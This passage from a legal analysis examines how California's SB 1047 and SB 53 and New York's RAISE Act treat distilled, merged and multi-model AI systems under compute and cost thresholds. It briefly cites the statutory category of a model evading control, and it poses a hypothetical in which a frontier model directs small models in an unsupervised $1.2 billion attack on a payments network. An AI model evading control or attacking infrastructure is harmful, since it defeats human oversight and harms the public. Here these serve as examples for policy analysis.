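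"Similar or equivalent capabilities" was the vaguest condition. The phone maker's offline translator would not have met it, because a model that only translates can do very little of what its teacher can. A general assistant that matches its teacher on school exams but solves half as many hard programming problems might or might not have met it. Given the act's purpose, a court might have compared the abilities most likely to lead to a disaster, but the definition did not require it to. A developer also could not have been sure whether a student model met the condition until it had trained and tested the model, a problem that a compute threshold avoids.

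Finally, the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind. Suppose company A trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, company B distilled it into a $20 million student, and company C distilled B's student into an $8 million one. B's model would have been a frontier model, but C's would not, because its teacher qualified only through distillation. C's model would not have been a frontier model either if C had distilled it directly from a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

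The clause set no minimum for how much of the training material had to come from the teacher model. Much of the web now contains chatbot-written text, and almost any new model learns from some of it. But "produced by applying knowledge distillation" suggests a deliberate method, so a court would probably not have counted text that a developer collected by accident.

### What did $5 million buy?

At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for 3.6×10^24 operations. Training a student model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 operations and costs about $1 million. Training one with 70 billion weights on the same amount of text costs about $8.8 million. The $5 million floor therefore excluded models small enough to run on a phone or laptop but still covered many medium-sized models.

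The June text also narrowed the calculation of compute cost. The March text included compute used "in training a model", while the June text counted only "the final training run". This matters for distillation because the teacher model must first generate the student's training data. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a teacher with a trillion weights needs roughly 2×10^24 operations, or $2.8 million, to generate a trillion tokens. If the student's own training run then cost $4 million, the whole project would cost $6.8 million, but the student would probably stay under the floor.

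### Who owed anything?

The original act imposed duties only on a "large developer", a person who had both trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the compute for training such models.

Suppose a newcomer spends $6 million distilling another company's frontier model and has never trained anything else. Its student is a frontier model. But the newcomer is $94 million short of being a large developer, so it needs no safety protocol and does not have to report incidents. Even the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm does not apply to it. (The original act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through certain weapons or through crimes a model commits with no meaningful human intervention.)

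Now suppose a large laboratory has trained the teacher for $278 million and spends $6 million on an identical student. Before releasing the student, the laboratory must have a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

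The table assumes that the teacher qualifies and that no student's own training passes 10^26 operations.

| Distilled model | March 2025 text | June 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's only model, costing $6 million | Frontier model, no duties | Frontier model, no duties | Not a frontier model |
| Large laboratory's $6 million student | Frontier model, full duties | Frontier model, full duties | Not a frontier model |
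| Large laboratory's $1 million student | Frontier model, full duties | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Seventeenth $6 million student from a company that trains nothing else | Frontier model, full duties | Frontier model, full duties | Not a frontier model |

The $5 million floor mainly benefited large laboratories, which no longer had any obligations for their cheapest distilled models. It made no difference to newcomers, although it looks like protection for small companies. In March the same figure had been part of the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million. That version gave almost no relief to a laboratory that had already trained a $278 million teacher model.

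The $100 million total protected small distillers, and it seems to have had no other function. A frontier model of the first kind cost more than $100 million by definition, so anyone who trained one had already spent enough to be a large developer. The total could matter only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled. *RTFB the RAISE Act* expected the first part of the definition to reach only a handful of frontier laboratories. The distillation clause would have added few other companies, and its main effect was to cover more of those laboratories' own models.

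The clause did affect the newcomer's student model indirectly. A large developer had to describe in its protocol how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A $6 million student model counted as another frontier model, so the teacher model's developer had to consider what others might distil from it.

If someone then used the stranger's student model to cause a disaster, the harm would have counted against the laboratory only if the laboratory's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. The March text had required only that the laboratory made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

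The original act had no separate clause for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy is normally the same size as the base model, so it did not count as a distilled model. Whether or not the copy was a frontier model, a company that fine-tuned it on an ordinary budget had no duties under the act because it had not spent $100 million.

### When somebody sold the model

Under the original act, a company that had trained nothing could become a large developer only by buying a frontier model from its developer. The seller had to transfer "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and keep none for itself. The buyer then took on the duties of a large developer. A bank that bought a laboratory's $6 million student model on these terms would have needed a safety protocol before using it, because the act counted a company's own use as deployment. The amended act has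 no equivalent rule for buyers.

An open-weight licence would not have triggered the clause, because the developer normally keeps the copyright and the right to license the model to others. In a private sale, a developer could have avoided the transfer just as easily by keeping some minor right.

The wording was also careless about the seller, since it began "If a person subsequently transfers" without requiring that person to be a large developer. Under a literal reading, the newcomer could have had no duties for its student, sold it to a hospital and made the hospital a large developer. A court would probably have avoided this by reading the clause as transferring the seller's duties to the buyer, so that a seller with no duties had none to pass on.

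### Why did the clause go?

The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, gave a general purpose for the act. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the bill's statement of intent, which was to require safety reports for powerful models "in order to limit critical harm". That explains why the sponsors might worry about a cheap model with a frontier model's abilities, but the statement does not mention distillation, so their reason for the clause has to be inferred from its wording.

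The reason for removing distilled models is only slightly clearer. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new oversight office. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the use of compute cost to decide which companies the law covered. City & State noted that the compute-cost test would have reached firms with a lot of investment and little revenue, including Chinese ones. The article doesn't list distillation among the sponsors' wins or losses, and neither sponsor mentions it in the comments quoted.

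The clause was probably lost because Hochul started from a text that lacked it, not because anyone set out to remove it. The sponsors used their bargaining power on other things, and restoring the clause would also have meant restoring a definition of compute cost that the new text did not otherwise need.

Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", which could describe a phrase like "similar or equivalent capabilities". But the changes she then described, in the message that Berman and Oberfield quote, were about safety frameworks and incident reports. They also report that technology companies lobbied aggressively for a milder law. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy", and a New York-only distillation rule would have been part of that patchwork.

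### Was the original act ever in force?

The original definitions were nominally in force for eight days. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists them as effective on 19 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* (2026) gives the same date. Both houses had passed the replacement by 11 March. But the legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

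The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) omits the RAISE Act from its March list, which includes three other laws starting on the 19th. Whoever compiled the list may have known that a replacement was coming. But the omission did not postpone the act, and the bill that later postponed it was still unsigned.

The replacement left some doubt about whether the distillation clause applies until 2027. Under the version in the New York State Senate's records, the original act's starting date changed to 1 January 2027 immediately, but the repeal of its contents takes effect only on that new date. The better reading is that the change suspended the original act on 27 March, since the legislature plainly meant to give companies until 2027. The state's online code fits this reading, because New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) has only the new wording, marked as effective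 in January. Someone could still argue that a later starting date does not suspend a law already in force, and that the distillation clause therefore survives until January.

A large developer that released a $6 million distilled model between 19 and 26 March without publishing a protocol may technically have broken the law, but an attorney general would have had little reason to sue because both houses had already voted to replace the text.

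### Could SB 53 count the teacher's compute?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not mention distillation. Whether a student is a frontier model depends on which operations count toward its total. Suppose the $6 million student's teacher took 2×10^26 operations to train and generated a trillion tokens for the student.

| What goes into the total | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.3×10^24 | No |
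| That, plus the teacher's writing | 6.3×10^24 | No |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 2.06×10^26 | Yes |

Curl has argued that a distilled model's compute total may need to include its teacher's compute. The wording leaves some room for this, because the list of what counts is not exhaustive and the student could not have learned what it did without the teacher. Leaving the teacher out would also create a large loophole, since a company can get much of a frontier model's ability using a few percent of the compute.

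But the text fits fine-tuning much better than distillation. The counting rule covers the original training run and modifications that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Distillation normally leaves the teacher model unchanged and trains the student in a separate run. A New York court that applied the rule to distillation would also have to explain why it was restoring a rule that the legislature had repealed. That history does not bind California, although its legislature could have copied New York's distillation clause when it passed SB 53, a few months after New York's legislature passed the clause.

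Counting the teacher's training would also cover too many models. Every general-purpose student of a frontier model would count as a frontier model, however small, and many developers could not calculate the total because they don't know how much compute their teacher's training took. Counting only the operations the teacher used to generate the training data is easier to defend, because those operations are part of making the student. This would rarely change the result, but a student whose own training took 9×10^25 operations would cross the 10^26 threshold if the teacher had used another 2×10^25.

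The argument for including the teacher's training is stronger when the student is built from the teacher's weights. Some developers cut weights out of a large model and then train what remains on the large model's output. The result is still a modified version of a preceding model, so the original training run arguably belongs in its total.

Even if the teacher's compute counted towards the model, the newcomer would probably not be a frontier developer, because it has not itself used that much compute. Whether the teacher's compute counts matters more for a large laboratory, which is already a frontier developer. If the laboratory keeps the teacher for its own staff and sells only the student, neither state requires a transparency report on the teacher, because the laboratory has not made it available to anyone else. If the student is not a frontier model, it probably needs no report either,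 unless a court accepts that a separately trained model is a "substantially modified version" of its teacher.

The laboratory would still have to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the teacher internally, but these summaries are confidential. If a customer used the student to make a biological weapon, the attack would probably also fall outside the amended act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires an incident "involving a frontier model".

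## Do the laws reach a system assembled from several models and tools?

If one model in a combined system took more than 10^26 operations to train, that model stays within all four texts, whatever anyone connects to it. If every model in the system is below the threshold, the system is almost certainly outside them, even if training the models took far more than 10^26 operations in total. The best argument that the laws do cover such a system rests on the word "system" in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

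### A frontier model inside a larger product

Suppose a logistics company rents access to a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and connects it to a web browser, an email account and a program that runs code. The company does not change the model's weights and spends nothing on training.

SB 1047 dealt most directly with combined systems. In AGORA's copy, its list of derivatives ends with "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software". Grammatically, the derivative is the copy of the model, not the whole product, so the browser and a small model running beside the large one would have stayed unregulated. The original developer would have had to test what its model might do with such additions. The logistics company would have had no duties, because it did no fine-tuning.

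The logistics company has probably combined "a copy" of the rented model with other software, even though the model stays on the developer's machines, because the bill's examples of post-training modifications include giving a model tools and integrating it into other software. The developer would also have controlled that copy, so it would have had the extra duties that came with control.

The original RAISE Act had no category for derivatives, but the New York State Senate's text required developers to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether their models could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

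SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have neither a derivative category nor a testing rule of this kind. But making a model available for "combination with other software" counts as deployment, so the developer needs a transparency report when it offers a new model to companies that build products. Neither law requires a report on those products. The logistics company is not a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a model.

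Combinations of models and tools still matter to a large frontier developer's risk assessments. A developer that sells access to software companies can foresee that they will connect its model to browsers and code tools, so an assessment of the model alone would leave out much of what customers do with it.

A developer may also put its own frontier model behind a router with two cheaper models. Customers then use the frontier model some of the time, and the definition of "deploy" does not require them to choose it or know when they are using it. The developer therefore needs a report on the model even if the router sends it only one question in twenty.

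New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement probably does not apply to the logistics company, though the provision is badly drafted. The New York State Legislature's text applies the penalty to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model" without a statement. The act does not define a large frontier model, but the drafters most likely meant a large frontier developer's model. A company that runs a product on someone else's model could be said to operate it, but the penalty is for lacking a statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

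### The exclusion for harm done with other software

Three of the four texts exclude some harms that a model causes together with other software.

| Text | When does the harm not count? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | When the covered model did not materially contribute to the ability of the other software, "including other models", to cause or materially enable the harm |
| Original RAISE Act | No such exclusion, but the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm |
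| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | When the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm |

Only SB 1047 mentions other models. This wording confirms that the drafters thought of models as a kind of software, so a covered model working with three small models was "combined with other software" under the bill's list of derivatives.

Under SB 53 and New York's replacement, it seems a frontier developer can still rely on the exclusion when the other software is itself a model. Someone could argue otherwise from the missing words, but a model running on a computer is software in the ordinary sense, and nothing in either law suggests a narrower meaning. The point also has little practical effect, because both laws already limit catastrophic risk to cases where the developer's activities with a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the disaster.

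SB 1047's version of the exclusion had an odder problem, because it depended on what the covered model contributed to the *other software's* ability to cause harm. If a covered model found a flaw in a power grid's controls and exploited it through an ordinary web browser, it would have added nothing to the browser's abilities. On a literal reading, the exclusion would then cover the harm, even though the model had found and exploited the flaw. A court would surely have rejected that result, especially as the bill required a liberal construction. SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to the model's contribution to the harm.

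The enacted laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, have a narrower exclusion than SB 1047 for information that people could find elsewhere. SB 1047 would have let a developer cite a smaller model as the other source, but the enacted laws require a source "other than a foundation model". If a small general-purpose model in the same system could have given the same dangerous instructions, the developer of the large one might have had a defence under SB 1047, but not under the enacted laws.

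In the enacted laws, these exclusions narrow the definition of catastrophic risk but not of frontier model. A developer that could show its model contributes nothing to a dangerous combination would still have to publish a transparency report when it released the model. The exclusions would instead affect the content of its risk assessments and, after a disaster, whether it has an incident to report. The exclusion would have mattered far more under SB 1047, because the Attorney General could have sought damages for the harm.

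### How would anyone prove a material contribution?

Suppose a company runs a system in which a frontier model makes plans and three small models carry them out. One scans networks, another writes code and the third sends messages. With nobody supervising it, the system breaks into a payments network and causes $1.2 billion in damage. The frontier model's developer says the small models caused it.

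The company's logs would be the first evidence. The frontier model's contribution was plainly material if they show that it selected the target, identified which flaw mattered and corrected the code when it failed, and trivial if it only translated an error message. Cases in between are harder to judge, because a plan several pages long may contain only one useful idea.

An engineer could also rebuild the system with a small model in place of the frontier model and let both versions attack a copy of the network. If the original succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and the altered version in 3, the frontier model accounts for most of the system's success. If the altered version succeeds in 38, the frontier model's developer has a good argument that its model contributed little.

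Even then, the regulator could argue that the frontier model contributed materially, because neither law defines "materially" and a contribution can be large even if something else could have replaced it. In negligence cases, California courts commonly ask whether a cause was a substantial factor in the harm, and one harm can have several such factors. The attack followed the frontier model's plan, even if another model could have written an equally good one. The developer would prefer a test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. The statutory wording fits the regulator's approach somewhat better, because "contribute" is a natural word for one cause among several.

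Dividing the work raises another difficulty, separate from the exclusion. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk must arise from an incident involving "a frontier model doing" one of three things: giving expert-level help with certain weapons, engaging in an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. In the payments case, small models sent every command to the network. The developer could argue that its frontier model only gave advice, and that advice counts only when it concerns weapons.

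SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were broader than the enacted laws on this point. Both covered criminal conduct by "an artificial intelligence model", which could have been any model, as long as the regulated model caused or materially enabled the harm. Both also covered soliciting a crime and aiding and abetting it, words that the enacted laws leave out. A court could still treat a model that directs an attack as engaging in it, much as the criminal law usually treats a person who directs a theft as guilty of theft. But the developer could argue that directing an attack is not engaging in it, an argument that was not available under the two earlier texts.

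### Can a system be a model?

Now suppose no part of the system is above the threshold. A company trains three models with 6×10^25 operations each, one for conversation, one for programming and one for science, and puts a router in front of them, so customers see a single assistant. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, each model costs about $83 million. Together, the three models take 1.8×10^26 operations and cost about $250 million.

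The argument that this assistant is a frontier model starts from the definition of an "artificial intelligence model". AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines this as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended act uses the same words. An assistant made of three models and a router is an engineered system that turns inputs into outputs.

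The assistant also fits the definition of a foundation model, perhaps better than its parts do, because it is plainly general-purpose, while the programming model alone might be too specialised. On this argument, training the assistant took all the operations that went into its parts, and the company performed them all itself. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally, but New York's act has no such clause.

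This argument matters only when one company has itself trained enough of the parts to pass 10^26 operations in total. A bank that runs a chat service on three models rented from three suppliers would not become a frontier developer, because it used no computing power to train them.

Even so, it is probably wrong. The laws use the singular throughout the relevant text. The threshold applies to a model that "was trained", and the counting rule covers "the original training run" and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". The three-model assistant had three original training runs, and none of its models was made from another. Each law also defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts, and a router may be a few lines of ordinary code with no weights.

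The rest of the wording distinguishes a model from a combination that includes it. Developers deploy a frontier model for "combination with other software", and the exclusion concerns a frontier model "in combination with other software". In both phrases, someone combines an existing model with other software, which would make little sense if the combination were itself the model.

The word "system" in SB 53's definition of "artificial intelligence model" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single model is a machine-based system too. The drafters may have reused a familiar definition. SB 1047 used almost the same wording to define "artificial intelligence" in general and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined.

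The consequences would also be strange. A company might train twenty models for twenty different customers over several years, using 6×10^24 operations for each, or 1.2×10^26 in total. If an engineer then put all of them behind one router, the company would become a frontier developer without training anything new, which is hard to reconcile with definitions based on training.

The available evidence of the legislature's intent supports the same reading. A California Assembly committee analysis lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the final changes that narrowed SB 53. Where the drafters wanted to include smaller models, they wrote "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", as in SB 53's whistleblower protection, which covers safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models. The law also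 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents with smaller foundation models. Neither provision applies if the company has trained only the three models in the example, because it is then not a frontier developer.

Officials have not addressed the question. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page that invited comments on the definitions until June 2026, repeats the statutory wording and gives no guidance on systems of several models. Curl asks whose compute to count when a model is fine-tuned from a base model or distilled from a teacher, but the parts of the assistant are not derived from one another.

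### When the parts train together

Many large models contain something like a router. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights form groups called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. Engineers train the experts and that component in the same run, so the result is one model. The company cannot get under the threshold by dividing its compute by the number of experts.

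The three-model assistant would therefore be a frontier model if the company trained all its parts jointly, adjusting every weight to reduce the errors of the whole system. That would be a single training run of 1.8×10^26 operations.

The answer is less clear if the company trains the three models separately and then trains them together with the router for a final stage of 10^24 operations. Because that stage adjusts all the weights together, the earlier runs begin to resemble early stages of a single training run. A regulator would have a reasonable argument for counting the operations from every stage. The company would answer that it started from three foundation models, while the counting rule refers to one preceding model.

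### What if someone merges the models?

Merging models produces a single set of weights, so the result is clearly one model, but it is unclear how much training to count.

Averaging weights usually works only when the models come from the same base, because otherwise a given position in one model's weights has no useful relation to the same position in another's. If the three models of 6×10^25 operations are versions of one base model, each total includes the same B operations used to train that base. Counting those operations only once gives a combined total of B + 3 × (6×10^25 − B), or 1.8×10^26 − 2B.

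| Training of the shared base | Further training of each version | Total, counting the base once | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 1.4×10^26 | Yes |
| 4×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 10^26 | No, exactly at the threshold |
| 5×10^25 | 10^25 | 8×10^25 | No |

The merged model can exceed the threshold only if the shared base took less than 4×10^25 operations to train. Counting the base three times would give 1.8×10^26 whatever the base's size, but the base was trained only once.

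Even the total of 1.4×10^26 is open to dispute under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. A developer could argue that only one version is the "preceding foundation model", so the count is 6×10^25 plus the few trillion operations of averaging. It could also argue that nobody trained the merged model. The better view, as with a model that several companies train in turn, is that all the training that shaped the final weights counts. On that view, a company that did all that work is a frontier developer. If a hobbyist merged three downloaded versions, the merged model might be a frontier model, but the hobbyist's own computation would be negligible.

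SB 1047 had no counting rule, so the same argument would have depended only on the words "trained using". The 1.4×10^26 operations cost about $194 million, which satisfies SB 1047's cost condition if all the runs count. The merged model fails the original RAISE Act's $100 million condition because only the final training run counted towards it, and no run here costs more than $83 million.

### Computing at the time of use

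Once a model is in service, it performs operations every time it answers. None of the four texts counts them towards the threshold.

Running a model can take a very large number of operations. At two operations per weight, a model with 100 billion weights needs 2×10^11 operations for each token. A service that produces 2 trillion tokens a day with that model performs 4×10^23 operations daily and passes 10^26 in 250 days, while the model's training compute stays the same.

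Most of that comes from having many customers, but a company can also use more computation on one question. It might have a small model write a thousand answers and a second model pick the best, which takes roughly a thousand times the computation and can give a much better result. Systems of several models often gain their ability this way. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research institute, listed this growing use of computation after training among the developments that may make training thresholds obsolete.

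The counting rule in the enacted laws includes the operations used to generate the answers if the company scores the answers and uses the scores to adjust the weights, because that is reinforcement learning. The rule does not include those operations if the company only sends the best answer to a customer and leaves the weights unchanged.

The original RAISE Act came closest to recognising the issue. It required a developer's tests to consider whether someone could run its model "with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. This requirement applied only to existing frontier models, and the replacement dropped it.

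### Could a company have escaped SB 1047 by splitting a model?

A company that wanted to avoid SB 1047 might have trained three models of 6×10^25 operations each instead of one of 1.8×10^26. The bill contained several rules against avoidance, but none would have required adding the three models' operations together.

One rule voided contracts that shifted liability to customers. Another let a court disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. If the company had set up three subsidiaries to train one model each, the second rule would not have made them liable. None of them would have trained a covered model, so there would have been no violation.

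The definition of "person" leads to the same result. It included a group "acting in concert", so the subsidiaries might have counted as one person, but that person would still have trained three models. New York's definition can likewise treat several companies that train one model as one person, but it doesn't combine several models into one.

From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, for example to 5×10^25 operations, and each of the three models would then have used enough compute to meet it. But each model cost only $83 million, and the agency could not have changed the $100 million condition. The models would have been covered only if the price of computing had risen above about $2.40 per chip-hour.

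The rule for large computing clusters was less tied to single models. An operator would have had to check any customer that used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model", even if the customer was not training one. A company that trained three smaller models there, or ran a great many copies of them, could have triggered the check. The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask whether it intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the resources it used to "train or operate" models. The Attorney General could have requested the records, so the state might have learned of such a system even though its developer would have had no duties under the bill.

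The original RAISE Act's $100 million test for large developers added up spending across frontier models only. The three models in the example were not frontier models, so the sum was zero. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating companies based on characteristics such as their total yearly spending on AI research or computing. Such a test would include the $250 million however the company divided it.

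### Five systems under the four texts

In the table, "covered" means that the law's text applies to at least one model in the system, not that whoever assembled the system has duties. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a column because their relevant definitions match. The merged versions share a base model trained with 2×10^25 operations, and the company in the fourth row trained its models in separate runs.

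| System | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model with tools added by a customer | Covered: the combined copy is a derivative | Covered: the model is still a frontier model, and its developer must test for combinations | Covered: the model is still a frontier model, but nobody reports on the product |
| A router over three existing models of 6×10^25 operations | Not covered: no model passes the threshold | Not covered: no model passes the threshold | Not covered: a router does not join separate training runs |
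| The same three merged into one set of weights | Arguable: one model, but no rule for adding the runs | Not covered: the final training run costs too little | Arguable: 1.4×10^26 operations if every version's training counts |
| The three trained by one company as parts of one product | Arguable, but weak: "model" has no definition, and the bill requires a liberal construction | Not covered: a model may be an "information system", but the final training run costs too little | Arguable, but weak: "system" favours coverage, and "the original training run" tells against it |
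| A frontier model directing several small ones | Covered: the combined copy is a derivative, and the harmful act may be another model's | Covered: the harmful act may be another model's | Covered, but it is arguable whether an attack by the small models is the frontier model's conduct |

A product can move from one row to another without its maker doing anything. If a start-up's router sends questions to three rented models and a supplier replaces one of them with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, the system now contains a frontier model. If the supplier is a frontier developer, it must publish a transparency report on the new model. The start-up still has no obligations and may not know about the change.

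## What have drafters and critics said about leaving combined systems out?

No legislator or official behind these laws appears to have explained publicly why the laws leave out systems assembled from models below 10^26 operations, or whether anyone intended this. But they did discuss small models often and at length.

A law could address small models and still miss combined systems. A regulator can test a single model trained with 10^25 operations and find out whether it can design a nerve agent. But testing models one at a time will not reveal that three such models, each harmless alone, can break into a bank when they work together.

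### The argument over small models

Senator Wiener explained the threshold most fully in a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2 April 2024 analysis of SB 1047. He believed that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations, and that testers had seen warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. A model above 10^26 would be larger than any yet trained, so nobody could rule out such capabilities without testing it.

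Wiener also acknowledged that training compute predicts a model's average performance better than its performance on any particular task. This limitation matters because a catastrophe may depend on a model being very good at one or two tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected in the same analysis that the definition was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because a small model could be riskier than a large one. The California Assembly committee partly agreed in its analysis of 18 June. It thought a model of GPT-4's size was unlikely to cause critical harm, but that a model trained with about 10^25 operations might one day be able to, and that models above 10^26 might prove completely harmless. Its solution was to let a state body change the threshold, so the test would still have measured one model's training.

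Wiener also defended the bill by saying that it spared small firms. In June 2024 he described its targets as "well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models", according to MultiState. He also stressed that its spending thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). A start-up's small size is a good reason not to burden it with audits, but it does not show that its product is safe.

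In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's opponents about small models. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the models the bill covered, or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

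Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His decision is easier to understand if his main concern was the burden on developers, since a disclosure law requires much less of them. But his objection about false security also applies to SB 53, because it leaves out small models too.

The legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need another law. But in AGORA's copy, the finding concerns only "foundation models", which are general-purpose by definition. It therefore covers the smaller models Newsom described but not the specialised ones, and it does not mention models working together.

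An example in the committee papers supports Newsom's point about specialised models. In its analysis of 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) illustrated the risk of chemical weapons with a drug-discovery system that researchers altered in 2022 to look for toxic molecules. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. If Wiener was right about the size of models in 2024, no system built in 2022 could have come near 10^26 operations. A drug-discovery system also lacks the general purpose that SB 53 requires of a foundation model. The committee therefore used a system outside the bill to explain why the bill was needed, although making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules.

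### What the California Report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models, whose abilities can power many "downstream AI applications". Under that description, a combined system is something people later build with a frontier model, and a combined system that contains no frontier model does not clearly fit.

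The July committee analysis quotes the academics' conclusion that training compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". They still thought compute might be the most attractive cost-based measure, because data set size and money spent are hard to compare between developers. They also advised policymakers to watch how companies divide computing power between developing models and running them.

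A filter of this kind can spare a harmless large model from further rules, but it cannot identify a dangerous system below the threshold, so a regulator needs some other reason to examine that system. The academics pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations but also lets the regulator consider a model's tested abilities and number of users. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator to a model that the numerical thresholds miss. These criteria still apply to a model, so they might not cover a system of several models.

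The committee responded to the academics' doubts about compute by adding a revenue condition to SB 53, at first $100 million and later $500 million. Because a company has to meet both the compute and revenue conditions to count as a large developer, the change removed companies from the bill's coverage and added none. It also relied on a general measure of a developer's size, which the academics had cautioned against because small organisations can build risky models and large firms in other industries may only be trying AI out. The trade groups quoted this warning to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025.

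The version of SB 53 before the committee in July 2025 included a finding that the threshold of 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The enacted law omits this finding. It would have become outdated as computing got cheaper, but without it the law contains no explanation for the threshold.

### The nearest anyone came to combined systems

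Several people involved with the California bills mentioned systems made of more than one part, but none asked whether the thresholds should apply to such systems.

| Date | Who | Remark | What it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Quoted federal guidance that risks can come from a system's "interactions with other AI systems" | AI risk in general |
| June 2024 | California Assembly committee | Removed an exemption for "an application developer using sourced models" | Loopholes in the definition of a developer |
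| September 2024 | Newsom | Asked whether the law should judge "the system's actual risks" regardless of compute | Whether to regulate by size or by risk |
| July 2025 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Noted that AI agents can delegate tasks to other agents | The abilities of new models |
| September 2025 | Three trade groups, in a letter to the same committee | Asked lawmakers to recognise third parties who "build on top of a foundation model" | Limits on the original developer's duties |

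The exemption that the Assembly committee removed in June 2024 is the best evidence that the drafters had thought about companies that build products from other people's models. It expressly excluded those companies, along with cloud platforms and ordinary users, from the definition of a developer. The committee removed it because it worried that a company like OpenAI might buy a computing cluster, train its next model there and claim the exemption for clusters. It was not trying to regulate companies that build on other people's models. The new definition covered only people who trained or heavily fine-tuned a covered model, so those companies remained outside it.

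The committee's analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, on systems in which one AI hands work to another "with little to no human oversight". A few pages later, the analysis defined the bill's scope by the training of a single model. Perhaps the committee assumed that the agents would all be copies of a frontier model, in which case the definition would work, but the analysis does not discuss this.

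The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the technology trade group TechNet wrote the September 2025 letter. They warned that SB 53 "does not account for the complexity of the AI value chain" and that companies further down the chain could increase a model's risk. But they wanted a guarantee that the original developer would not be responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They proposed no new duty for the companies doing the modifying or building, so their amendment alone would have reduced the original developer's duties without adding to anyone else's.

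In New York, neither Senator Gounardes nor Assembly Member Bores appears to have publicly explained why their bill covered only the largest models, or to have publicly discussed systems that combine smaller ones.

### Does safety depend on the model or on the system around it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on the system that contains a model and on how people use it, so it is not a property of the model. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a similar objection to SB 1047. Suppose a model writes a polite email asking a customer to confirm account details. The email is routine if a bank sends it and fraud if a thief does, but the text is the same, so no test of the model can tell the two uses apart.

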